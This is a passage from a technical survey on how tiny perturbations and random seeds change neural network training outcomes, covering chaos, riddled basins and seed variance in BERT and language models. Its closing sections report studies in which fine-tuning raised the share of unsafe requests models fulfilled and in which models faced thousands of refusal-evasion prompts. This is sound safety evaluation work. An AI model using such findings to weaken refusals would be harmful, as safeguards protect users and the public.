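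The step at which training becomes stable probably depends on the training recipe. In experiments by Frankle and colleagues, VGG-16 became stable after only 1,000 steps, even though different data orders disturb training much more than a 10⁻⁷ change to the weights.

### Pretrained networks

Fine-tuning starts from weights that are well past this early phase, so it should be more stable. Kwok and colleagues confirmed this for ResNet-50s pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After full pretraining, changes of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier, whereas a randomly initialised ResNet-20 had diverged after a change to one weight. Longer pretraining made these ResNet-50s more stable.

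For language models, longer pretraining sometimes had the opposite effect. BERT is an older language model that researchers mostly use to classify text. Kwok and colleagues took BERT checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned them on five tasks. On two of the tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable, with the highest barriers. On one of these, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, that checkpoint also reached the best accuracy after fine-tuning, 91% compared with 89% and 84% for the other checkpoints.

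OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, showed the same trend on school mathematics problems. Among the image models, a transformer with an extra round of training had barriers ten times higher than those of another transformer of the same size. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining fits the weights too closely to the pretraining data and makes them brittle, but they did not test this. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs per setting, so small differences between checkpoints may be noise.

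### Growth that is not exponential

Kwok and colleagues found that in ResNet-20, neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and nudges of very different sizes produced nearly the same curves. If a single Lyapunov exponent described the whole of training, the distance would instead grow by the same factor in each equal stretch of steps. A nudge ten times smaller would also leave the copies a tenth as far apart, until the distance became too large to grow further.

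The fine-tuning results for ResNet-50 show the same thing in numbers. These are the final differences after a nudge at the very beginning of fine-tuning:

| Size of nudge (σ) | Final distance in weights | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 40.4 | 0.00 |

Making the nudge a thousand times larger increased the final distance by less than 3%. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* reports a similar pattern for an OLMo model with 1.5 billion weights. 200 steps after relative nudges of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ at the same checkpoint, the weights of the two copies differed by 0.021% to 0.024%. The gap from the smallest nudge had grown about 230-fold, and the gap from the largest only 2.4-fold.

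So small gaps do grow, and faster than large ones. An exponent describes a gap's growth only while the gap is small enough to grow in proportion to its size. In these experiments, any such stage must have ended early, because the later size of the gap did not depend on the size of the nudge. This is also why a more precise starting point may not help much. By comparison, the exponential growth that Jiménez-González and colleagues measured at very high learning rates lasted about 30 steps.

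For OLMo, the initial stage may have been even shorter. In a check over three steps, a nudge of 10⁻⁶ grew by a factor of roughly 30 to 40 per step. The measure includes the direction of the next update as well as the weights, so this growth rate is not a Lyapunov exponent for the weights. Updates are tiny compared with the weights, so a minute gap in the weights can noticeably change the direction of the next update. Rounding may also contribute, because the network did much of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. In that format, a change of one part in a million either disappears or becomes a much larger one.

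After the initial stage, the gap between the ResNet copies kept growing for thousands of steps, but more slowly than exponentially. Kwok and colleagues do not determine the cause. One possibility is that two copies with different weights compute different gradients from the same batch, and these differences accumulate like the random pushes described earlier.

These results support only part of the Lyapunov account. Early training is sensitive in practice, since a negligible change produces a different model. But no single exponent describes how the gap grows, and the formula for the prediction horizon can apply only to the first stage, if at all. The results also cast some doubt on the expectation that fine-tuning steps are close to the identity. If they were, a nudge of 0.00001 would have left ResNet-50 with a far smaller gap than a nudge of 0.01.

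### A language model whose loss hides the change

The main experiments in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* use a language model with 77 million weights, trained from scratch for 5,000 steps. At each of ten checkpoints, the researchers made two copies of the model, changed the weights of one by a hundred-thousandth of their size, and continued training both on the same batches.

After 200 more steps from the step-2,000 checkpoint, the two copies still had nearly the same loss on held-out text. But they ranked a different token first at 35.7% of positions and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. Only one of 128 generated 64-token passages was the same in both copies. In a set of 200 two-choice questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at exactly 56.0%, so 14 answers must have become right and 14 wrong. Guessing would score 50% on these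 questions, which suggests that the model was nearly undecided on many of them. A stronger model would probably change fewer answers.

The same nudge had much less effect at step 4,000 than at step 2,000. After 1,000 more steps, copies nudged at step 4,000 disagreed on 1% to 1.5% of top-ranked tokens, compared with about 27% for copies nudged at step 2,000. Nudging the running averages that AdamW keeps had about as much effect as nudging the weights.

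The effect was also much smaller in the OLMo model, whose training was more like fine-tuning because the model was already pretrained and the learning rate was low. On average, nudging its weights changed 2.3% of its top-ranked tokens and between 0.2% and 1.5% of its benchmark answers after 200 steps. About a third of its generated passages changed.

In a version of the OLMo experiment that used the Muon optimiser for most weights, training on different batches had a larger effect than nudging the weights. Nudges changed between 1.1% and 1.9% of top-ranked tokens, while a different stream of batches changed 13.3%, 8.7% or 3.0%, depending on the checkpoint. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, two runs with different seeds differ mainly because they see different batches, and much less because training amplifies tiny errors.

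#### The sensitivity score

The researchers also looked for a way to recognise sensitive checkpoints without training two copies. They start with a tiny random displacement of the weights and use derivatives to calculate how an AdamW step would transform it. The size of the result is

n = √(a² + b² + c²),

where a is the change in the weights relative to their size, b is the relative change in the next update, and c is the fractional change in the factor by which AdamW scales each weight's step. For the small model they repeat the calculation three times on one fixed batch, rescaling the displacement to size 1 after each repetition. The score is ln(n)/3, with n from the last repetition.

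The score was 1.116 at step 2,000 and 0.163 at step 4,000. These scores correspond to responses of about 28 and 1.6, respectively, to a displacement of size 1. According to the paper, the score, which uses only the last repetition, is not a finite-time Lyapunov exponent and serves only to rank checkpoints.

High scores occurred in limited windows of training. In three runs with different seeds, the highest score came at step 2,000, 1,500 or 3,500, and the lowest at step 4,000 or 5,000. The learning rate may explain much of this. The schedule set it at about 87% of its peak at step 2,000 and 23% at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints of the main run, how far the copies' updates later differed correlated at 0.98 with the learning rate, but only 0.64 with the score. When the researchers compared checkpoints from different seeds at the same step and learning rate, those with higher scores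 had a hardly larger gap afterwards and slightly less churn. The score therefore probably adds little information beyond the learning rate.

#### Damping the sensitive windows

The researchers then trained the small model again and damped AdamW during four 500-step windows in which the first run had scored highly. In these windows they lowered the learning rate slightly, shrank the running average of the gradient, slowed changes to the running average of the squared gradient, and limited the length of each update.

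With damping, the nudge at step 2,000 changed 0.83% of top-ranked tokens after 200 steps, instead of 35.7%. The share of changed benchmark answers fell from 16.2% to 0.07%, and 88.3% of the generated passages stayed the same. But damping also made the model worse. Its final loss on held-out text rose from 3.92 to 4.03, which means it typically gave the correct next token about 10% less probability.

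Most of this improvement seems to come from the damping itself, which also slows learning, and little from using the score to choose the windows. When the researchers applied equally strong damping in the windows with the largest gradients instead, the nudge changed 0.76% of top-ranked tokens and 0.13% of benchmark answers, and the final loss was almost the same. Choosing windows by the score did preserve more of the generated passages, 88% compared with about 80%.

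### Why the measures disagree

Two models can differ greatly by one measure, such as weight distance, loss barrier or churn, and not at all by another. With the earlier loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², the weights sum to 1 at every point on the line between the two end states, so the barrier is zero, but the two models can still give different answers. With the loss (w² − 1)², a barrier of height 1 separates the end states −1 and +1, but the two models give the same answers if the network's output depends only on w².

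In real networks, distance, loss barriers and churn also don't always rise together. When Frankle and colleagues separated two copies of ResNet-20 after 2,000 steps, the copies ended with no barrier between them, even though they were more than half as far apart as the network travelled during all of training. For ordinary networks, churn was also about the same whether the copies separated early enough to have a barrier between them or late enough to have none. Fort and colleagues found less churn between copies that separated later, but it remained considerable even within one low-loss region. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barrier rose together in ResNet-20 but were almost unrelated in BERT on some tasks.

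Loss and churn also disagree because close decisions between tokens can change while the average loss hardly moves. Suppose one copy of a language model gives "the" a probability of 30% and "a" a probability of 29%, and the other copy has these numbers reversed. The copies rank different tokens first, but their losses at this position differ by only 0.03. Which copy has the lower loss depends on the word that actually follows, so over many positions these differences largely cancel. The top-ranked token is certain to stay the same only if no token's score (the number from which the model computes its probability) moves by more than half the first token's lead over the second. In generated text, even if each token had only an independent 1% chance of changing, only about half of all 64-token passages would stay the same.

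Churn is the most relevant of the three measures for anyone who uses or tests a model, because it counts changed answers. The loss barrier shows whether averaging the weights of two models would give a working model. Weight distance is hard to interpret on its own.

Churn also has to be interpreted alongside accuracy, because more accurate models have less room to disagree. Two image classifiers that are each wrong on 11% of images can disagree on at most 22% of them. Frankle and colleagues therefore measured disagreements as a share of the maximum possible. In versions of ResNet-20 with most of the weights removed, this share fell from 50% to 21% once training became stable, so the copies had become more alike than their improved accuracy alone would explain.

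## Would a more precise starting point make the outcome predictable?

When experimenters nudged one of two identical copies of a network during training, the copies ended up almost as far apart even when the nudge was a thousand times smaller. In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025) propose that this happens because starting weights that lead to different end states can be so finely interwoven that extra precision hardly helps to predict where training will end. They consider this a deeper limit than chaos. In Lorenz's equations, a small error ruins the forecast of the path, but the trajectory stays on the same attractor. In the case they describe, nobody can tell in advance which attractor the weights will reach.

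### Smooth, fractal and riddled basins

How much more precision helps depends on the boundary between the basins of attraction. In the example dx/dt = x − x³, the boundary is the single point x = 0. If the starting values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and known to within 0.01, the outcome is in doubt for 1% of them. Halving the uncertainty to 0.005 also halves that share, to 0.5%.

A fractal boundary, like that of the driven pendulum, has detail at every scale, so more starting points lie close to it than to a smooth one. But an ordinary fractal boundary takes up no volume. Almost every starting point still has a small neighbourhood where all points lead to the same end state, so anyone who knows the start precisely enough can predict the outcome.

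In a riddled basin, any region around a starting point, however small, includes a part with a volume greater than zero that leads to a different outcome. Two basins can also riddle each other, so that each has holes everywhere that belong to the other.

The uncertainty exponent φ puts a number on this. Take two starting points that differ by at most ε in each weight, train both in exactly the same way, and let f(ε) be the probability that they reach different end states. For small ε,

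f(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

Halving the uncertain share f therefore requires dividing ε by 2^(1/φ). A smooth boundary has φ = 1, so halving ε halves f. A fractal boundary has a φ between 0 and 1, and a riddled basin has a φ near zero. For a network with d weights, the boundary has dimension d − φ, so at φ = 0 it has as many dimensions as the weight space.

The table shows what this means for a developer who switches from single to double precision, which makes rounding about 500 million times finer:

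| φ | Gain in precision that halves the uncertain share | Uncertain share left after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 0.0000002% of the original |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 0.004% |
| 0.08 | about 5,800 times | 20% |
| 0.0126 | about 8 × 10²³ times | 78% |

The last two values come from the small network described next. Even for these values, f in principle falls to zero as ε shrinks. Double precision adds about nine decimal digits, which would help considerably at φ = 0.08. At φ = 0.0126, however, halving the uncertain share takes about 24 more digits.

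### A network with four weights

Ly and Gong looked for riddled basins in about the smallest network that could have them. It has one input x, two neurons and four weights:

output = ½ · [v₁ · tanh(√2 · u₁x) + v₂ · tanh(√2 · u₂x)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function, u₁ and u₂ are the neurons' incoming weights, and v₁ and v₂ their outgoing weights. They trained it to fit eight random data points, using all eight at every step, so nothing about the training is random once the starting weights are fixed.

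If the two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. The states with identical neurons form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights, so a run that starts on this plane cannot leave it. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the states in which one neuron's weights are the negatives of the other's form a second plane with the same property. Most randomly initialized runs that do not diverge approach one of these two planes.

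At a learning rate of 2.5, training on the plane of identical neurons is chaotic. The largest Lyapunov exponent within the plane is 0.156, so a small error there doubles about every four and a half steps. The two exponents for directions off the plane are −0.065 and −0.205. A run that starts slightly off the plane therefore moves back towards it on average, but only weakly, since its distance from the plane shrinks by about 6% per step in the slower direction.

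There are large fluctuations around this average. Ly and Gong cut a long trajectory into segments and calculated the slower off-plane exponent for each one. It was positive in 25.3% of 32-step segments, 9.4% of 128-step segments and 0.8% of 512-step segments. While the exponent is positive, a run near the plane moves away from it. If this lasts long enough, the run escapes and either goes to the other plane or diverges.

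These two facts together create the holes in the basin. Whether a run meets a long repelling stretch depends on its path within the plane. That path is chaotic, so it depends on ever finer digits of the starting weights. Starting closer to the plane makes escape less likely but never rules it out. Every start that ends on the plane therefore has others near it that escape.

Ly and Gong trained the network for 1,000 steps from each point on a 2,047 by 2,047 grid of starts and coloured each point by its destination. The basins form a butterfly-like pattern, and magnification shows that areas that look uniform are full of points with other destinations. From 10,000 pairs of starts at each value of ε, they estimated φ at 0.0126 ± 0.0002. Another calculation, at a learning rate of 2.7, gave a φ of 0.080, with a largest exponent of 0.119 on the plane and −0.019 for the slower direction off it.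 The riddling disappeared at a learning rate of 0.1, while at a rate of 1, riddled areas existed alongside ordinary ones.

The result for this network is strong but only partly proven. Ly and Gong derive the planes mathematically but calculate the Lyapunov exponents numerically. The theory of riddled basins also requires repeating trajectories within the attractor that push nearby runs away from the plane. Ly and Gong infer these trajectories from the positive segments rather than finding them directly. In one long simulation on the plane, the weights moved chaotically for about 94,000 steps and then suddenly diverged, so at some learning rates the apparent attractor may be only a long transient.

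The small network also shows that different final weights can compute the same function. Reversing the signs of both weights of one neuron leaves the network's output unchanged but turns identical neurons into opposite ones. Every state on one plane therefore has a counterpart on the other that computes the same function. A user who saw only the outputs could tell whether a run had diverged, but not which plane it had reached.

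### Half a million larger networks

Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 networks, including image classifiers and BERT, with several optimisers and data sets. Their main example is VGG-12, an image classifier they reduced to 12,036 weights. They trained it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after mislabelling half of the training images. This made the task harder and made the runs approach their end states sooner, which saved computing time. The networks still classified about 97.6% of test images correctly.

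In these runs, some neurons in the last hidden layer vanish, meaning their weights shrink almost to zero. Ly and Gong define a network's destination by which neurons have vanished after 30 passes through the data. On a grid of 255 by 255 starting points, they found 1,772 destinations, thoroughly mixed together.

Next, they chose one starting point in a mixed region, drew 1,000 starts around it for each value of ε, and trained from each start on the same batches in the same order. The share of pairs with different destinations hardly changed across ten orders of magnitude in ε. The estimated exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002, both on GPUs and on CPUs with fully deterministic arithmetic.

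Even the smallest change the number format allows had the same effect. When Ly and Gong flipped the last binary digit of one weight, 60.7% of the resulting networks reached the same destination as the original. The probability that exactly one of two randomly chosen networks reaches this destination is 2 × 0.607 × 0.393, or about 48%, close to the level at the larger values of ε.

The corrupted labels do not explain the result. With correct labels, the exponent was −0.003 ± 0.007. Ly and Gong also report similar behaviour in the other settings they tested, including training on the full data at every step.

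### Could ordinary chaos explain the flat curve?

For the larger networks, Ly and Gong call their evidence "riddling-like" because they could not check the conditions they had checked for the small one. The flat curve rules out a smooth boundary at the scales they measured, but it could still come from a combination of ordinary chaos and several end states.

If training amplifies every small error until it is large, and only then settles into one of many end states, the initial size of the error will have almost no effect on the probability of a different outcome. The amplification per step can be small. Over the roughly 14,000 steps of the VGG-12 runs, an average exponent of 0.002 is enough to enlarge an error more than ten-billion-fold. An ordinary fractal boundary with a very small φ would also look flat over ten orders of magnitude.

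Strictly speaking, a basin can be riddled only in the limit of infinitely long training. After any fixed number of training steps, the weights of a network with tanh neurons are a continuous function of its starting weights. In exact arithmetic, if a run's vanished neurons are clearly below the threshold after 30 passes, the same neurons must therefore vanish from every starting point within some neighbourhood of the original, though that neighbourhood may be extremely small. Ly and Gong expect the outcomes of some starting points to change with further training.

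Deterministic arithmetic makes a run repeat its own rounding errors exactly, but two runs from neighbouring starting points still round differently. Once ε is smaller than those errors, the curve mostly measures the effect of rounding.

Whether the basin is riddled or just a very fine fractal may not matter much to a developer, since in both cases specifying the starting point to a few more digits will not make the result predictable. Exact repetition, which Donaghy and colleagues made possible for OPEN-1B, works whatever the shape of the basin.

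In one version of their paper, Ly and Gong go further and call the destination of training undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can predict it correctly for almost all starts. This again concerns training that never ends. For a run of fixed length on a real computer, carrying out the run always gives the right answer. Developers would like a method that needs less computation, and undecidability in the infinite limit does not rule one out for finite runs.

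### From different weights to different answers

Many of the 1,772 destinations may be equivalent. A network that has lost its third neuron can compute the same function as one that has lost its fifth, if the remaining neurons are the same but in a different order. Ly and Gong therefore also measured churn between pairs of trained networks and fitted it with a power of ε, which gives what they call a functional uncertainty exponent.

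In the main VGG-12 example, churn levelled off near 2.9% as ε shrank. Each network was wrong on only about 2.4% of images, so this is about three-fifths of the largest possible disagreement. With correct labels, churn averaged 3.5% and hardly fell as ε shrank by six orders of magnitude. It then dropped abruptly to zero, which Ly and Gong attribute to floating-point errors.

Both results are for a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.001, churn with correct labels was only about 0.4%. Ly and Gong also compared the networks' outputs and internal representations, and the networks were more alike at the lower rate on all 32 measures of similarity. So the sensitivity depends strongly on the training recipe, even though the network's symmetries stay the same.

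In the experiment closest to fine-tuning a modern language model, Ly and Gong fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then made slightly different copies of the fine-tuned weights and compared models trained from them. At a learning rate of 0.00005, close to the best, churn averaged 27% and did not fall as ε shrank by ten orders of magnitude. At a learning rate of 0.0000001, churn was 0.1%.

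The 27% disagreement rate is surprisingly high. Each review has only two possible answers, so when two models disagree, exactly one is wrong, which means the models' average error rate was at least 13.5%. Many moderate disagreements could produce this rate, but so could a minority of failed runs that ended up guessing, since a model that guesses disagrees with any other on about half of the reviews. An average over 50 pairs does not distinguish between these explanations. The contrast with the lower learning rate is also less informative than it looks, because that rate is 500 times smaller and gave the weights much less opportunity to move.

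BERT is also very different from current chat models, which are larger and generate text. Ly and Gong perturbed BERT after it had already been fine-tuned, whereas repeat fine-tuning runs normally start from the same pretrained checkpoint. Their result is a good reason to repeat the experiment on larger models, but it is not an estimate of how those models would behave.

### Performance and reproducibility

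If high learning rates cause the sensitivity, lowering them should reduce it, but may also produce worse networks. When Ly and Gong trained VGG-12 with corrupted labels at a range of learning rates, 0.1 gave the fastest convergence and the best average performance on test images, but outcomes at that rate were irreproducible. They conjecture that, in general, the settings that produce the best networks also make individual networks less reproducible.

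Other results give some support to a link between instability and better performance. Ly and Gong cite work by Herrmann and colleagues in which removing instability harmed performance. Damping AdamW in the language model with 77 million weights likewise made training less sensitive and the final loss worse. The link is plausible because a large step can both help a network learn quickly and weaken the pull towards a symmetric plane.

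But the trade-off disappeared when Ly and Gong trained VGG-12 on correct labels, although the irreproducibility at a learning rate of 0.1 remained. The comparison of learning rates also used only five runs at each rate. Wrong labels may matter because a network that fits them closely does worse on the test images, so a training recipe that prevents it from settling could help. Ly and Gong did not test this explanation.

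*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) describes another fractal, found by mapping which training settings, such as learning rates, led to successful training and which made it diverge. Mathematicians draw the Mandelbrot set in a similar way, by repeating a simple calculation and recording whether the result stays bounded. The boundary between successful and divergent training was fractal in every case, including networks with tanh and with ReLU (another common activation function), linear networks with several layers, training on small batches and training on a single example. Sohl-Dickstein found new detail at scales spanning more than ten orders of magnitude.

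This is a weaker kind of unpredictability than riddling. The boundary is thin, so a developer can move away from it to settings where small changes no longer decide whether training succeeds or diverges. Divergence is also easy to notice, because it does not produce a usable model. In a riddled basin, by contrast, neighbouring runs can all succeed and give models with similar accuracy but different answers.

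The two kinds of fractal may nevertheless be related. Ly and Gong report that when a basin in weight space has holes leading to several destinations, the corresponding map of settings can have boundaries where three or more outcomes meet at every point. They also note that the best-performing settings tend to lie near the edge of divergence. The unpredictable outcomes that Liang and Montúfar found also occurred near the largest workable step size. A developer who tunes the learning rate for the fastest training may therefore move into the region where the starting weights matter most.

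## How differently do language models behave when only the seed changes?

Ly and Gong changed the weights on purpose, which developers rarely do. But developers often change the seed when they repeat a run. Several research groups have trained one recipe many times with different seeds and compared the finished models. These experiments measure how far apart repeat runs end up, rather than a Lyapunov exponent, and some also give clues to the cause.

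### Hundreds of copies of BERT

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks. Every run started with the same roughly 340 million pretrained weights and added a final layer of 2,048 random weights, which turns BERT's output into one of two answers. One seed set the new layer's weights and another set the order of the training data. The team tried every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on three of the tasks, and of 15 on the fourth.

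On the fourth task, which had 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was only about 0.3 percentage points. On the other three, which had between 2,500 and 8,600 examples, it was 6 to 10 points on each task's own scale. Part of this spread came from failed runs, which did little better than always giving the most common answer. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also found large differences between five fine-tuning seeds on some tasks. On one of the small tasks that Dodge and colleagues had used, the variance in accuracy was 18.22, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

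Dodge and colleagues found that the two seeds mattered about equally, but in their results neither had much effect alone. On a paraphrase recognition task, the standard deviation was 0.061 over all runs, 0.058 among runs that started with the same new layer, and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. If the two seeds had contributed equally and independently, fixing one would have lowered the standard deviation to about 0.043. So whether a run succeeded depended mostly on the combination of seeds, or on noise that neither seed controls.

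A failed run is easy to recognise from its score. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found differences between models that the ordinary test score did not reveal. They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, and any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

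McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that share the same words but differ in structure. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this one, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% depending on the model. A model that assumes a sentence implies any other sentence with the same words will get all of these pairs wrong, but it can still get a good test score because the assumption works well on ordinary examples.

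The models that handled these examples better also seem to lie in a different part of weight space. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues sorted the 100 models by their accuracy on this kind of example and by whether a loss barrier separated them, and got essentially the same groups both ways. Different seeds had therefore led runs from the same pretrained weights to separate low-loss regions, and in this case the region affected behaviour.

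### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a general explanation for such results. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently on other data. A developer who checks only the ordinary test score cannot tell them apart, so an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one is used. The earlier loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² is a small example of underspecification.

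D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong rule works well on the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any well-trained model should learn to use them, and repeat runs should share the defect. If a defect varies between seeds, models with and without it probably fit the training data about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues tested for such variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records, and found it in all four.

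If the training data fit both the shortcut and the correct rule, runs with different batches can learn different rules even if training never amplifies a small error. This explains the spread among McCoy and colleagues' models without chaos.

But underspecification does not determine how large a disturbance is needed to move a run from one solution to another. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing the last digit of one weight was enough. Training can therefore be underspecified and also show sensitive dependence, so that several solutions are acceptable and it is hard to predict which one a run will reach. Adding examples that rule out the shortcut would still help, since sensitivity does little harm if all the solutions behave alike.

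### The case that most of the variation is harmless

Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (first titled *Calibrated Chaos*) that repeat runs of ordinary image classifiers hardly differ in quality. Jordan trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 photographs 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, which seems to justify training several times and keeping the best run.

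To test this, Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. Their advantage on the first half came from luck with those particular images and did not carry over to new ones.

Jordan's explanation is that runs make nearly independent errors. Suppose a run misclassifies image i with probability εᵢ, and an error on one image makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The variance of a run's score on n images is then

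(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimates that the runs' true accuracy (accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images) had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

With two classes, the average error rate is enough to predict the variance. The argument relies on a property called calibration, which trained networks approximately have: of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. Take the images that a share q of runs label "cat". A share q of them are cats, which 1 − q of the runs get wrong, and the remaining 1 − q are not cats, which q of the runs get wrong. The average error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance for a single image is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate, so the variance of the score on n images is about

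error rate / (2n).

With 10% errors and 1,000 test images, the standard deviation of test scores is about 0.7 points. So some variation is unavoidable, and a developer can estimate it without repeating the run.

However, this argument concerns averages. Independent errors mean that two runs with the same score are wrong about different images. In Jordan's experiment, 36% of runs classified one particular image correctly and 61% another, so for those images the seed largely decided the answer. Jordan's result is therefore compatible with the churn of about 10% that Summers and Dinneen measured. (Jordan also repeated their experiment and confirmed that tiny changes are enough to cause this variation, although the result depended on the length of training.)

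Ly and Gong conjecture that the settings that produce the best networks make individual networks less reproducible. Jordan's results are evidence against this as far as average accuracy is concerned. Among the learning rates Jordan tried, 0.5 gave both the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance, and doubling it to 1.0 raised the estimated variance in true accuracy about fivefold. These results do not settle whether individual answers are reproducible.

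#### Outside the training data

Jordan reports two exceptions, the first of which is unstable fine-tuning. Across 1,000 runs on the paraphrase task, the true accuracy of the larger BERT had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT. Repeating the larger model's fine-tuning and keeping the best result can therefore produce a better model.

The second exception is test data that differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches.

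McCoy and colleagues' sentence pairs are a far more extreme example. If errors were independent, scores on as few as 100 swapped sentences would have a standard deviation of at most five points. A range from 0% to 66% is far too wide for that, so the errors must occur together, as they would if some models follow the shortcut consistently and others only sometimes. A longer test of the same kind would measure these differences more precisely but would not average them away.

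### Refusals and cognitive biases after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data can also lack examples of safe behaviour. A company that fine-tunes a model on general questions and answers, for instance, usually includes no requests that the model should refuse. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general data sets without safety questions, using five seeds for each combination of model and data set. They used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

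The models received 440 unsafe requests after each of five passes through the fine-tuning data, and their harmfulness score was the share they fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The largest difference between seeds was in Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes through the same data, a difference of about 40 requests.

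Sampling noise may account for part of this gap, because the models generated their answers with some randomness. Fraser and colleagues also got noticeably different scores when they tested the same model five times. If each answer were an independent coin flip, the highest and lowest of five such scores would typically differ by four or five points, and a gap of nine would be rare. But this was the widest gap among 40 combinations of model, data, training length and sampling setting. So the increase in harmfulness is better established than the exact size of the seed effect.

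The content of the data had a clearer effect. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose much less than when they used the original answers.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction data sets with three seeds, and tested them for 32 cognitive biases. One is the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to an equivalent one with a 10% death rate. Bias scores varied between seeds only slightly more than scores on a standard knowledge test, but some individual biases were almost absent with one seed and clear with another.

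Itzhak and colleagues then compared the whole pattern of biases across models. Models with the same pretrained weights resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The same grouping appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training data, so this experiment cannot show whether the similarity comes from the pretraining data or from the particular pretraining run.

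*The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared BERT models pretrained with different seeds. It fine-tuned five models from each one and measured gender bias in how they matched pronouns to occupations. The average bias for each pretraining seed had a standard deviation of 0.11 across seeds, compared with the 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference. Most of the variation in these averages therefore came from the pretraining run.

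### 150 models from 25 sets of pretraining data

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues published the most direct comparison of pretraining data, pretraining runs and fine-tuning runs. They started with 75 existing language models of a billion weights each, pretrained on 25 different bodies of text with three seeds for each. They then gave every model the same post-training, which is fine-tuning to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, with two seeds, producing 150 models. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

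Every model then answered 3,212 prompts that try to get around its refusals, 20 times each. An automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not, which gave a non-refusal rate for every prompt and model. Chang and colleagues measured how closely two models agreed by correlating their rates across prompts. A correlation of 1 means that one model's rates predict the other's perfectly.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by √(ρₐρ_b), where ρₐ and ρ_b measure how consistently each model's rates come out when measured again. For example, if both are 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81. These are the corrected averages:

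| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run (different post-training seeds) | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither pretraining run nor data | 0.779 |

If two models share a pretraining run, one model's rates account for about 97% of the variance in the other's (0.984²). This falls to 66% if they share only the data, and to 61% if the data differ as well. The order was the same for all 25 bodies of text. Chang and colleagues also found a large gap between the first two kinds of pair in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and when they used different safety data.

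Even the lower correlations overstate how much unrelated models have in common, because some prompts work better than others on almost any model. Chang and colleagues estimated and removed the general effect of each request and template in a subset of 1,212 prompts, which combined 300 requests with 91 templates. The difference in correlation between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only data then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The most effective template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data.

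#### Repeating pretraining with the same seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed. The reruns had identical starting weights, data order, hardware and software, so they differed only through rounding. The correlation averaged 0.844 across all three runs. For the same body of text, it was 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run and 0.814 between models from different seeds.

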